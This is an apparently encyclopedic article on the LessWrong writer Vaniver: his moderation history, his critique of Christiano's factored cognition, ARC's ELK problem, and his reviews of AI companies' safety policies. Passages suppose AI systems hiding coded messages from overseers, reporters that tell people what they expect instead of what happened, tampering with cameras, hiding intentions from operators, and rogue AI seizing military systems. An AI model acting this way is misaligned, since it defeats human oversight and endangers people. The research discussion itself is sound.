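# Vaniver's views on AI alignment and strategy

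## Who Vaniver is and his part in LessWrong and MIRI

Vaniver is the online name of Matthew Gray, formerly Matthew Graves, who writes about human reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Most of his work appears on LessWrong, a public forum on those subjects that he helped revive and later moderate. He has also worked as a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that building smarter-than-human AI with present methods would probably kill everyone. His main concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. He has criticised attempts to solve large problems by splitting them into small questions, reviewed AI companies' safety policies, and in May 2024 co-wrote a post calling for more alignment start-ups.

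In *User:Vaniver*, his undated profile on the forum's old wiki, Graves describes himself as a writer at MIRI who was previously a data scientist and, before that, a doctoral student in operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions in large organisations and systems. He lists simulation, optimization and decision analysis among the field's topics, and tells LessWrong readers to think of it as "Industrial Rationality". He drew on this background for two series of posts, one on decision analysis and one on control theory, the study of how a system holds some quantity near a target by correcting its errors.

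He came to the forum through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI. In the profile he says he has a policy of making his confusions public, because other people then notice when he is wrong and tell him. He also declares "Crocker's rules", meaning that he invites blunt criticism without the usual courtesies. He warns that many of his old posts and comments no longer reflect his views, so an old post is good evidence mainly of what he thought when he wrote it.

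The surname Gray appears in one of his comments on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. The same collection, *All of vaniver's Comments + Replies*, also shows how he treats opponents. Someone had posted rules of thumb that lead people to dismiss AI risk, such as the complaint that nobody can test the claims. Vaniver objected that the list came close to mocking these concerns. He thought some of them pointed to real difficulties in finding out what is true, and that a useful list would separate those from the misunderstandings.

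### The forum and the institute

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in February 2009, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, and filled it with essays he had written for an older blog, *Overcoming Bias*, now known as the Sequences. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the running total, called karma, affects what people see and what a user may do on the site. According to the EA Forum entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction around 2013, Scott Alexander, another of the site's leading writers, began putting most of his work on his own blog, and by 2015 activity had dropped to a fraction of its peak.

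MIRI is older. Its founders set it up in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its present position has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI is likely to pursue goals that nobody chose. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could lead a system to the same rewarded behaviour.
2. Present training methods cannot reliably prevent this. Developers can watch what a system does in tests, but that does not tell them what it would do once it had other options.
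3. A failure may be impossible to correct, because a system more capable than its makers could resist their attempts to change it or switch it off.
4. Development of such systems should therefore halt.

The case for a halt depends heavily on the third step. Someone who expects trouble to show up early, in systems too weak to resist correction, can agree that AIs are likely to have goals nobody chose and still see no need for a halt. A job at MIRI doesn't show which of these steps a writer accepts, so finding out which ones Vaniver accepts requires reading his own arguments.

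### Reviving LessWrong

Vaniver's largest piece of public work on LessWrong began with a proposal that leaned towards closing the site. He made it in his post *LessWrong 2.0*, which the archive of GreaterWrong (2015), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists under 9 December 2015 with 313 comments. He had already spoken to Nate Soares of MIRI and to Matt Fallshaw of Trike Apps, the company that maintained the site, and both were willing to make changes and fund them. He had also found a developer and asked many of the prominent writers who had left about a coordinated return. Everyone who answered was interested.

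He offered two explanations for the decline. The first was that the forum had succeeded, working like a booster rocket that gave MIRI enough money and publicity for Yudkowsky to do research instead of writing to win support. The second was that by 2012 people had said most of what they had to say about rationality, and nobody was sure what belonged on the site any more. Unsure where to post, people posted less, which reduced readership and led to even fewer posts. He added that people working on other causes drew on the forum's readers but wrote little for it, because MIRI and Yudkowsky had so strongly shaped its character.

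Vaniver named three jobs the forum still had: directing the community's attention to things worth reading, helping newcomers learn, and telling people about meetings near them. He could think of a tool that might do each job better, such as a page of links for the first and a wiki for the second. He concluded that the community should either make LessWrong fully functional for all three or stop new posts and keep the site as an archive, and he leaned "heavily" towards the archive. He worried that strangers still arriving through old links would find a ghost town and mistake it for the real community. Some readers disliked the idea of splitting the jobs between separate tools. One commenter valued having essays, news and meetings in one place, and said he probably would not bother with several.

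The response changed Vaniver's mind. The follow-up, *Upcoming LW Changes* (February 2016), announced an attempt to restore the forum. Vaniver wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallshaw had "empowered me as an editor". Ideally they would have examined every change to the site themselves, but they were too busy, so Vaniver would decide which changes to accept. Trike's developers still decided when a change went live and could refuse one that had too many bugs. One reader asked for a council with regular meetings, complaining that nobody could tell whether the people in charge had even considered an idea. Another doubted that new features would help unless good writers came back.

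The limits of this arrangement showed in December 2016, when Vaniver (2016) announced in *Downvotes temporarily disabled* that nobody could downvote for the time being. For more than two years the forum had struggled with a user called Eugine_Nier, whom a moderator had banned in July 2014 for mass-downvoting other people's contributions, and who apparently kept returning under new names. Vaniver called the measure a stopgap until administrators could see who had voted on which comment and so find the false accounts.

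Commenters wanted something less drastic than a total ban on downvotes. RomeoStevens suggested reserving downvotes for users with at least 100 karma. Vaniver answered that raising the existing threshold of 10 would be easy, but that even at 1,000 the culprit might have twenty accounts that qualified. When steven0461 proposed 10,000, Vaniver asked what use downvotes would be if only about 50 people could cast them while 5,000 could upvote. steven0461 replied that downvotes could still determine whether a plainly bad comment ended at plus one or minus two. He had a point, because a total ban is more lopsided than any threshold and could be justified only because it was meant to be brief. Another user, Error, described the underlying problem well, saying that nobody who cared about the site had direct access to its database.

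By then some members wanted one person to have clear authority, and several proposed Vaniver. By September 2017 he held the informal title of "benevolent dictator for life", an open-source software term for a project leader who has the final say. Other people built most of the new site. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the announcement of June 2017, credits the project to Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves (Vaniver). Habryka and Pace worked on it full-time, while Graves gave "part-time support and oversight from MIRI", so he was at MIRI by then.

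The team replaced the old code, a 2009 copy of Reddit's that almost no volunteer had managed to work on. It also planned to give a large group of trusted users small moderation powers, and to give more weight to votes from people whom other trusted users had voted up. The new site's open trial began on 20 September 2017, and a vote on moving it to the forum's main address followed in March 2018. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka dates his position as head administrator to that vote. Vaniver was thus chiefly responsible for the site between early 2016 and the relaunch, and he stayed on as one of several moderators.

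### A disputed ban

His best-documented decision as a moderator was to ban a long-standing user in December 2019. In *ialdabaoth is banned*, he explained that he judged the user to be manipulative in ways that would make the forum worse at finding the truth. He also acknowledged allegations about the user's conduct elsewhere, which the moderators had not investigated, and wrote that the ban was not a ruling on them either way.

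Vaniver compared the forum to a physics journal and a trading fund. A physics journal can judge a paper from a disreputable author by its science, but it may reasonably turn away someone who has fabricated data, since referees have trouble catching that. A trading fund that gets a proposal from a known fraudster has a harder task, because it must ask whether the idea is sound and whether it hides a trap, and must also doubt its own ability to spot the trap. He thought the forum was most like the trading fund, because much of what the user wrote concerned social dynamics and seemed to him at least partly designed to manipulate the reader. He still allowed one of the user's old posts to compete in the forum's annual review of its best writing.

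Many readers did not accept this. In the thread under *ialdabaoth is banned*, Tenoke complained that the post gave no examples of the alleged manipulation. Zack_M_Davis asked whether the moderators would have banned someone who wrote the same things but faced no allegations. He wrote that if their real motive was to avoid dealing with someone with a bad reputation, they should say so. The moderator jimrandomh, who had taken part in the team's discussion, conceded that they probably would not have banned a user who wrote the same things without the allegations, or one who faced the allegations but whose way of arguing troubled nobody.

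That is hard to reconcile with Vaniver's statement that the concern about manipulation was sufficient by itself. Vaniver replied that his standards had risen. He had previously been content to avoid being fooled himself, but had come to value what he called a community-wide immune system. By his new standards, he said, he would have banned the user in 2017, before anyone made the accusations public. Benquo saw a one-off ban with no wider policy behind it. Vaniver answered that the moderators were declaring their intention to act against highly manipulative people next time before there were clear victims. He granted that nobody has perfect insight into their own motives.

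Davis also distrusted the immune system itself. He argued that when witnesses describe what happened to them, others can weigh the evidence, whereas a verdict that someone is a bad thinker lets senior members silence rivals and critics. Vaniver agreed that the process had fallen short of a court, mainly because nobody had a recognised mandate to try the case. But he feared the opposite failure more, because people seldom voice suspicions in public, especially when they think the suspect will retaliate.

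Tenoke's complaint is the hardest to answer. Vaniver had said openly that the decision relied partly on in-person meetings and material from other sites. Readers who had seen neither could not check this evidence and had to take the moderators' word for it.

He could be strict about procedure when colleagues made accusations. A later dispute on the EA Forum concerned a critical article that Habryka and Pace had published even though its subjects said it contained false statements and asked for time to prove it. Waiting would have meant about 40 hours of work. "Respectfully: so what?" Vaniver wrote. He also suspected that the haste had saved little time.

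### Later activity

Vaniver posted steadily in 2022 and 2023. His posts include notes on books about science and institutions, a proposal that AI developers pay outsiders who find flaws in their systems, and a piece on the security of advanced models. His list of posts also includes the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 grant report, a joint work published on 2 August 2023. The fund pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI. Vaniver is listed as a contributor to the report, but the list does not show which grants he assessed or which part of the text he wrote.

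The newest post on the list, about alignment start-ups, is from 31 May 2024. He has written little since, mostly comments. In 2025 Habryka banned the commenter Said Achmiz after years of trying to change how Achmiz argued, and a critic later charged that the forum had given up its founding values. Vaniver answered that he had never set out to refute those values and only ranked them a little differently. He thinks a culture comes as a package with good and bad effects, and that nobody makes a real one by picking a single justification and optimizing for it.

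## Why he thinks alignment is hard

Vaniver made his fullest technical argument about alignment in *Vaniver's View on Factored Cognition* (2019), a critique of a proposed solution by Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The proposal relies on factored cognition, which means splitting a large problem into small questions that separate workers, human or AI, answer in text. Vaniver doubted that such a system could be safe and still do the hardest work. His reasons are relevant to MIRI's distrust of current training methods.

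### Christiano's proposal

Suppose someone asks how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737, an example Vaniver uses. The worker who receives the question has about ten minutes, so she passes three smaller questions to other workers: how much space the cabin has, how much space one ball takes up, and what share of a space loosely packed balls fill. Those workers can split their questions further. If the answers are 200 cubic metres, 40 cubic centimetres and 60 percent, she multiplies 200 million cubic centimetres by 0.6, divides by 40 and reports three million balls.

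If every worker in a tree of this kind asks ten questions, the bottom row has a million workers after six rounds of splitting. At ten minutes each, they do about 83 years of full-time work.

Real people would be too slow and expensive, so developers would train a model to imitate the workers. They would then train another model to give in one step the answer a whole tree would reach, and use copies of it as the workers in the next tree. Christiano calls this repeated cycle iterated distillation and amplification, because the tree amplifies what one worker can do and the training distils the result into a single model.

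The plan has practical advantages. Ten minutes of a human assistant's time costs a few dollars, and developers can collect far more ten-minute samples of human work than ten-year ones. Nobody has to understand how intelligence works, because the learning algorithm works out how to imitate people. Each round starts from something people have some reason to trust. Vaniver joked that Christiano was in effect enforcing a "slow takeoff", in which AI passes the human level gradually instead of suddenly.

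### What the small parts are for

In April 2018, Vaniver wrote up an earlier set of doubts about Paul Christiano's plan. By 2019, he thought he had misread it. He had supposed that Christiano wanted to build a large aligned system by chaining together small aligned pieces. He wrote that those doubts were "correct objections to the thing I was hallucinating Paul meant". He now thought the plan only required the small pieces to be honest and use few resources.

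Here, a worker is honest if it puts all its effort into the question it received and every message it exchanges with other workers is in plain English that the operator can read. A model could in principle hide a code in its English, but training discourages this because developers penalize the model for responding differently from humans, who would not decode the message. An office where clerks did only their assigned work would be just as easy to audit, since an inspector could follow the official paperwork. But real clerks also flatter the boss and trade gossip, and training does not by default remove similar habits from models.

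The correction is partly about what "aligned" means. Some summaries of Christiano's plan do say that each round should preserve alignment, and another LessWrong user pressed Vaniver on this. If "aligned" means only that a system directs all its work at the task it was given, it is nearly the same as "honest". Vaniver explained that in 2018 he had used the word in a more demanding sense, to mean that he would be glad afterwards to have run the program. An honest worker can fall short of that by sincerely answering a badly chosen question.

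He warned that he might still be confused, and asked readers not to take him as speaking for Christiano.

### Honest workers and new methods

Vaniver argued that even if every worker is honest, it is hard to keep the whole tree both safe and general. If the tree uses only methods that people already know to be safe, it can solve only the problems those methods reach. To solve other problems, it has to develop new methods. That makes possible an inner optimizer, a search process that arises inside a trained system and may pursue a goal its makers did not choose. Vaniver expected this problem to appear in groups of workers, with nothing wrong inside any individual worker.

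A reader asked how that could happen unless some worker higher in the tree started it, and Vaniver answered that this was what he imagined. One tree of people might carry out a particular search, while another searched over ways of searching. The second tree might be more capable because it could improve itself, but the process it settled on might have aims that no worker had asked for. Each worker might only have compared two procedures and truthfully reported which scored better.

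This exchange suggests a defence of Christiano's plan. If some worker has to start the search, the instruction to do so appears in plain text, and developers could train workers never to give it. But a ban broad enough to be safe might also rule out the new methods that make the tree worth building. Vaniver thought that getting both safety and new methods would depend heavily on the manual for the system's overseers and on the training of the people whose answers the model copies. He did not show that writing an adequate manual is impossible.

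### Work that does not fit in a message

Vaniver thinks the main reason to build advanced AI is to accomplish what he calls megaprojects, such as curing cancer, which may take new research, as opposed to projects like finding out how one protein folds. Megaprojects involve a large "state", meaning everything a worker has to know to continue the work. In Christiano's tree, all of this state has to be passed on in written questions and answers.

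If an answer can be at most a page long, nobody can deliver a 300-page report of detailed instructions. A worker could bundle reports from the workers below her, but if she cannot read everything she passes on, rubbish can move up the tree unnoticed.

Designing a car illustrates another problem. A heavier engine needs a stronger frame, which adds weight, so the car needs bigger brakes and the engine may end up too weak after all. Vaniver would consider each part separately, then modify it as he learned what the other parts required. In the tree, the worker on the brakes cannot ask the worker on the engine anything. The information has to go up to someone above them both, who must see that it matters and send a new question down. Separate branches may also work out the same thing twice.

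The worker at the top could run the design in rounds, sending out revised requirements until the parts fit. That seems workable for a simple machine, but ten parts make 45 pairs that might conflict, a thousand parts make 499,500, and someone has to write out the changes again in every round.

Vaniver acknowledged that shared memory would help, because workers could read one another's notes. It would also weaken the honesty guarantee, since a worker could influence the others through its notes as well as its answer. He thought most human reasoning needs something like shared memory. He gave the example of James Maxwell, who he said lost most of his memory with age and partly made up for it with written records. The story fits Michael Faraday, an earlier pioneer of electromagnetism, much better, but the mix-up doesn't affect the point about notes.

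Vaniver also saw why Christiano might accept these drawbacks. Christiano wanted a plan that would work with whatever learning method proved most powerful. Someone who knows nothing about how a method works inside can impose only very simple constraints on it, such as limits on the form of its messages.

People can measure how much ability those constraints take away. Vaniver called his hunch that big thoughts need big contexts an empirical question that experiments could help answer. Finding that little ability is lost would weaken his objections about written state and sideways communication. It would do little to ease his worry about inner optimizers, because a tree that designs excellent cars may still have found its methods through a search that nobody can vouch for.

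### Who judges the method

The deepest objection concerns how the system learns to split problems well. Developers can ask the trained system whether a given split was good, since this is a question in English like any other. Vaniver considered this trick one of the core reasons to think the approach could work, but he also expected it to fail or to preserve the system's blind spots in dangerous ways.

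In the golf ball example, someone could check the estimate of three million by filling a 737 with golf balls and counting them, but that would not establish which style of thinking gives the most accurate estimates. A worker who overestimated the cabin's volume and underestimated how densely the balls pack might get close to the right number by luck. To compare methods such as dividing volumes and counting rows along each wall, the developers would need many questions with known answers, but they most want the system for questions whose answers nobody knows.

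That leaves the system two unattractive options. It can explore an enormous range of ways of thinking, which takes a lot of resources, or it can use its present way of thinking to decide whether that way of thinking is any good. Vaniver called the second option rubber-stamping.

Even with a reliable final score, training would have to assign credit among the many decisions in the tree. Styles that work separately can also fail in combination. In one style, the worker who estimates the cabin's volume might subtract the seats, while in another she leaves that to the worker above her. A tree that mixes the two may subtract the seats twice or not at all. Vaniver thought gradient descent would avoid this because it adjusts a model in many small steps rather than jumping from one style to another, but he left open whether future methods would rely on it. Developers still train their leading models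 with gradient descent, so this remains a worry about future methods.

Trying out a new strategy is also hard because everyone lower in the tree has to adopt it too. The worker at the top could describe the strategy in her questions, but then developers would have to train workers to obey whatever instructions they receive, which Vaniver called "a tremendous security hole". Creating new workers with the strategy built in avoids that, but developers could then no longer be sure that the system changes only gradually, and some of the plan's other guarantees depend on that.

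Vaniver says the plan lacks "grounding", by which he means the thing that a system's updates pull it towards over time. Testing against reality would provide grounding, but it might take so many examples and so much computing that the system could not compete with less careful rivals. Other sources of grounding might let the system drift in a direction nobody could bring it back from.

People face the same circularity when they revise their own methods. Science has improved anyway, but scientists had centuries of experiments to correct their mistakes. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to skimp on such slow, expensive testing.

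Vaniver wrote that the plan might work with a good human starting point, but that it "relies on more luck than I would like". After each large change in how it thinks, the system has no reliable way to check the result. Earlier versions may misunderstand the new one, and the new one would be checking itself with reasoning that may already have gone wrong. MIRI fears that a capable system could resist correction. If Vaniver is right, an error can last even if the system doesn't resist, because nobody is in a position to see it.

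### Knowledge the overseer cannot see

Two years later Christiano was himself working on a closely related weakness in human oversight. In December 2021 Christiano, Xu and Cotra (2021) announced ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK). Its motivating case is a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planning program uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model contains information about the tampering, but the predicted images don't show it. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

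ARC often illustrates this with a diamond in a guarded room. Training a "reporter" to answer questions about the room could produce one that translates what the prediction model contains, or one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, so rewarding answers that people judge correct does not favor either one. In Vaniver's grounding objection, too, the judge cannot see the difference that matters. ARC's researchers also guessed that an AI would understand some things that people could not, even with amplification.

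ARC ran a contest for solutions in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a thief might steal the diamond behind a screen that shows the camera a film of the untouched room, raising the screen faster on each attempt. The camera records the screen going up on the ninth attempt but not on the tenth. A reporter that translates would answer almost identically both times, whereas one that mimics human belief would switch from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe.

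ARC found a counterexample. The model might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. The truthful reporter would then be the one whose answers change sharply when the model's representation changes slightly.

Vaniver posted his submission to ARC's contest on 28 March 2022, after the contest had closed. He later reviewed the ARC announcement and praised the report for getting many people to work on the same problem at once. He thought the wider audience underappreciated how old the problem was, and as far as he knew it was still open. He valued the episode partly because it gave people a better sense of how quickly the field moves. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but said most of them explored approaches it had already considered. That fits Vaniver's view that progress is slow, though one two-month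 contest is weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

### Arguing about what nobody can test

Vaniver partly accepts the complaint that AI risk is "not empirically testable." In his comment on dismissive rules of thumb, he agreed that people do good work far more easily when they quickly find out whether they were right, and that a project with a single chance and no clear theory can't give them that feedback. He said this was the main reason he stayed away from AI safety for years, and that it still seemed a major challenge after he had decided to put up with it.

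Vaniver rejects the rule that one should trust only claims that somebody has already verified. The rule fails for claims about the future and for claims that would be ruinous to test. Someone who hears that putting lamb's blood on the door tonight will spare their child has to decide whether to do it before they can learn whether it works.

Vaniver acknowledged that most warnings of that sort are false. He wrote that the rule's usefulness depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which claims are accurate. A newsletter opinion posted under *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* gave the sceptical rules more weight. Its writer knew the arguments for AI risk and still found six of the rules compelling, including untestability and the poor record of people who predicted technological doom.

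Without tests, people have to reason about futures they can only imagine. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a discussion that followed a series of debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers, Vaniver asked how to do this. To him, Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one connected picture of the world, his "mainline", while other people often seemed to offer statements that were merely not absurd. Vaniver wondered whether Yudkowsky and the others differed only in how they expressed themselves or also in how they thought, or whether Yudkowsky was using narrow models like everyone else and was just more confident in them.

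Christiano replied that he spreads his expectations over many possible worlds, and that "mainline" rarely describes such a spread well. Rohin Shah, another participant in the debates, could not see why anyone would aspire to a mainline, since good reasoning means keeping a list of hypotheses and updating all of them. For example, if three futures have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, an event that happens only in the two less likely ones has a 60 percent chance of happening. Anyone who describes only the most likely future will leave that event out.

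Nate Soares of MIRI defended the demand for concrete pictures of the future. He argued that people often describe the future by listing properties and lose track of which ones can occur together, like someone who claims to be picturing a number that is both odd and even. To avoid this, he proposed describing at least one complete example. He thought almost nobody was visibly trying to do this for hopeful scenarios about advanced AI.

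Vaniver sometimes tracks between two and five fully worked-out futures, and sometimes only loose features that may not fit together. His mainline is the future with the most weight, even if that is less than half. This partly weakens Shah's objection, because a mainline in this sense need not be probable. Vaniver guessed that Yudkowsky had noticed more hidden contradictions than he had and was better at choosing which details to ignore, so fewer futures remained.

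Christiano's less flattering explanation was that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all possible futures, and dismisses any scenario that violates one. Someone who doubts the regularity sees the same scenario as one of many, each improbable only in its details. Asking both sides to describe their mainline does not settle whether the regularity holds.

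## How he judged AI companies' safety policies

AI companies have to decide whether to train their next model before anyone can verify what it will do. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its rules for that decision, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Vaniver reviewed the rules the following month, and within days he also compared the policies that six companies had written for a British government summit. He thought Anthropic's policy was much better than none, but he doubted its central method of continuing to build until tests gave a reason to stop.

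### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic modeled its safety policy on biosafety levels, the standards that set what protections laboratories need for a given pathogen. Level 1 organisms do not threaten healthy adults. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as HIV, and level 3 covers potentially lethal diseases that people can inhale, such as SARS. Level 4 covers diseases much like those at level 3 but with no vaccine or treatment.

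Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the same way. Earlier models were ASL-1, and Claude in 2023 was ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophe or could act autonomously. Biologists could name the pathogens at each level, but Anthropic had to guess about models nobody had built. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

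The commentary *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes the procedure at length:

1. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. The tests would trigger early, leaving a safety buffer of about sixfold before the model became dangerous.
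3. If a test triggered and the protections for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. It would resume once the protections were in place, or once it had shown that the test was too cautious.
4. If a model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

The two numbers are compatible. Suppose the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and danger begins at 6. A model at 0.99 units passes, and by the next test it can have grown fourfold to 3.96, so the tests still trigger before it becomes dangerous. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and the testers find them.

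### Vaniver's review

He began *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* (October 2023) by disclosing that one of his housemates and several of his friends worked at Anthropic. He also disclosed that he and his spouse held a financial stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though he said they were financially secure without it.

He particularly praised Anthropic's promises to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to make one person responsible for meeting the commitments and reporting on them every quarter. He thought both promises were genuine.

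His most important criticism was that "testing can only prove the presence of capabilities, not their absence." If testers try a hundred ways to get a model to plan a cyberattack and all of them fail, they have learned only that those hundred ways fail. A new ability might appear suddenly, or users might find a better way to run a model that had already passed. He wanted Anthropic to keep monitoring ASL-2 models after release to check that they still belonged at that level.

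He also pointed out that a company has to store and handle a new model before it knows the model's level. Treating the model as ASL-2 is convenient because the company can keep roughly its current security, but ASL-3 is the safer assumption. By the time testers discover that a model can spread itself across the internet, it may be too late to secure it, even if training stops at once. News of the pause could also leak, and thieves would then know that the company had something worth stealing.

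Anthropic measured the danger of a model's information against what people could already find with a search engine. Vaniver thought companies could get around this standard too easily, and preferred a fixed baseline, such as the search results of 2021. He acknowledged that this could be inconvenient, since a model held to a 2019 baseline might be unable to discuss the coronavirus.

A clause in the policy made this worse by letting Anthropic move a model down a level if dangerous information became more widely available, although Anthropic could not count what other companies' language models revealed. Vaniver accepted downgrades when defences improved, just as a disease can move down a level once doctors can treat it. But he did not think it would be fine for a chatbot to give out plans for small killer drones just because they had turned up on Google. A company whose model leaked such plans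 would also benefit if they spread by other means. He added that availability is not the only thing that matters, since Google might report a search for bomb-making instructions to the police and a chatbot's maker might not.

His last criticism was that the policy might work well at first and then fail. Anthropic could handle the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 and wrongly conclude that the same approach would work for the step to ASL-4, when models might be capable enough to disempower humanity. The plan relied on people foreseeing which tests they would need, or being wise enough to stop if they could not foresee them.

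### Safety buffers and a 10 percent chance

One commenter disagreed with most of this and expected that laboratories would find early signs of a dangerous ability if they looked for them. Vaniver asked how likely that was. The commenter replied that more sensitive tests could raise the probability almost as high as anyone wanted, and that this was therefore an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the policy's core assumption.

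That answer works well for abilities the testers have thought of, but less well for an ability nobody is looking for. More sensitive tests also raise more false alarms. Anthropic would judge for itself whether an alarm was false, and *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* warned that this could make alarms too easy to dismiss.

The commenter also thought the policy was clear about untested models. Anthropic would treat a model as ASL-2 until a test triggered, and the safety buffer meant this would happen before the model was dangerous. Vaniver agreed that buffers help, but replied that some model would still be the first to cross the line, and he would rather this happened in a lab that already had ASL-3 security.

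He imagined Anthropic's researchers giving a 10 percent chance to the next fourfold scale-up producing a model that tests at ASL-3. He asked whether that was low enough to go ahead, and what it would cost to upgrade safeguards too early. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose thieves would have a 1-in-20 chance of stealing such a model before the company could secure it, and a theft would do $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.05 × $20 billion, or $100 million, so upgrading first makes sense if the delay costs less than that.

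The buffer lowers this figure, because a model that triggers the tests should still be below the dangerous level. But the figure rises with repeated scale-ups. If each of five scale-ups has a 10 percent chance of producing an ASL-3 result, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. Vaniver's question remained unanswered, because Anthropic had set a threshold for test results but none for forecasts like this one.

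The commenter conceded that Vaniver might be right about the danger of early success but knew of no better plan. Vaniver said he was "moderately optimistic about 'just stop' plans" and was not yet convinced that scaling until the tests triggered a stop was dramatically better than stopping now. Either way, he hoped people would use the pause to develop alignment methods and prepare for advanced AI. He doubted that a model just below ASL-3 would be much more useful for that work than the ASL-2 models people already had. His position was close to MIRI's call for a halt, but he expressed it as doubt about the alternative and did not argue for stopping at length.

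### Ranking the companies

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, hoping to make their practices more transparent. Nate Soares reviewed the responses in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. Vaniver contributed to the piece under the name Matthew Gray. Soares thought no company came close to an adequate policy and would have given all of them an F. He wrote that Gray had read the policies more closely than he had.

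Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues also assessed the same documents for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Their review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, scored each company on 42 practices the government had recommended. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing, for a maximum of 84.

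| Company | Soares's rank | Vaniver's rank | Leverhulme Centre score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Roughly tied for 1 | 82% |
| OpenAI | 2 | Roughly tied for 1 | 74% |
| DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4, far behind DeepMind | 75% |
| Amazon | 5 | 5, slightly behind Microsoft | 58% |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 48% |

Vaniver and the Leverhulme reviewers disagreed most about OpenAI. The reviewers placed it level with DeepMind and Microsoft, with a gap of one percentage point, or about one point out of 84. OpenAI lost points mainly because it had not yet published its scaling policy, and Anthropic was the only company that had. Vaniver put off judging this until he could compare the two policies. He also gave OpenAI credit for admitting that current alignment methods would not work on systems much smarter than people and for saying it would solve the problem in four years, statements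 that a checklist hardly measures. He considered the deadline "wildly unrealistic" but liked that OpenAI had made a prediction that could prove false. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

In an earlier draft, Soares ranked Microsoft above DeepMind because DeepMind seemed to turn the discussion towards short-term problems such as bias, but Vaniver changed his mind. Vaniver thought DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine of the government's categories. DeepMind mentioned bias, but in the same sentence it also mentioned a system that helps someone assemble a bioweapon. Microsoft never brought up biological, nuclear or other catastrophic risks. Vaniver concluded that Microsoft wanted to keep its servers secure and obey the law, while DeepMind was thinking about how its product could help someone kill people.

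He did find evasion elsewhere in DeepMind's answers. When asked how it monitored misuse, DeepMind described using records from AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, to count the benefits to researchers. It did not mention checking whether anyone was designing harmful proteins. Soares moved DeepMind "a bit higher than Microsoft", though elsewhere in the published review he still wrote that Microsoft came closer to endorsing the right general ideals.

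Vaniver was cautious about judging companies' safety policies. He could not tell whether it mattered if a company offered at most $15,000 or $20,000 for reports of flaws, or whether a company that named no figure paid more or less. He thought a useful assessment would have to look at what companies had done. For the same reason, he was interested in Soares's proposal that independent actuaries, who price risks for insurers, estimate how dangerous each company is.

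### Takeover as a security problem

Inflection joined the list too late for the joint review, so Vaniver discussed it in a comment on LessWrong. The company wanted to build a personal AI to be an adviser and empathetic companion for years or even decades. He thought it said the right things about testing and security but ignored the risks of its own plan, because an AI that specialises in how people think and how to change their minds might learn sooner to hide its intentions from its operators. He also thought that such systems would do little to reduce the immediate danger from AI and that companies should build them much later.

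A commenter named trevor doubted that such an AI would understand people better than one trained on many books. Vaniver had offered no evidence that it would, and ordinary language models learn a lot about people from text. The commenter also advised people worried about AI not to oppose technology that governments consider vital to national security.

Vaniver replied that AI takeover is "fundamentally a 'security' problem". He thought a robot army had many benefits and would prefer it to a human one in many ways, but a rogue AI that gained control of it would be much closer to seizing power. Such an AI could also misuse self-driving cars, but far less easily than self-driving missile launchers. By this reasoning, the military uses that trevor wanted to leave alone are among the most dangerous to rush.

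In *Recommendation: Bug Bounties and Responsible Disclosure for Advanced ML Systems* (February 2023), Vaniver had already urged AI companies to learn from computer security. At the time, people were competing on Twitter to make new chatbots misbehave. They won attention for it, and everyone could copy their methods. He proposed that companies instead pay for private reports, as software firms do, and set a reasonable waiting period before the finder goes public. Companies would need staff to read the reports and clear guidance about what was worth reporting. He thought they should also warn one another about weaknesses their products share.

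In the comments on *Recommendation*, one reader feared that the proposal could backfire, because the public failures of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had made people take alignment more seriously and quiet repairs would have prevented that. Vaniver admitted that bug reports from users would not help with the risk of extinction, and joked that the trouble would start when the systems stopped sending them. He still thought the proposal was a move away from improvising. He also suspected that many safety-minded people would do more good running such shared services than simply calling for a stop.

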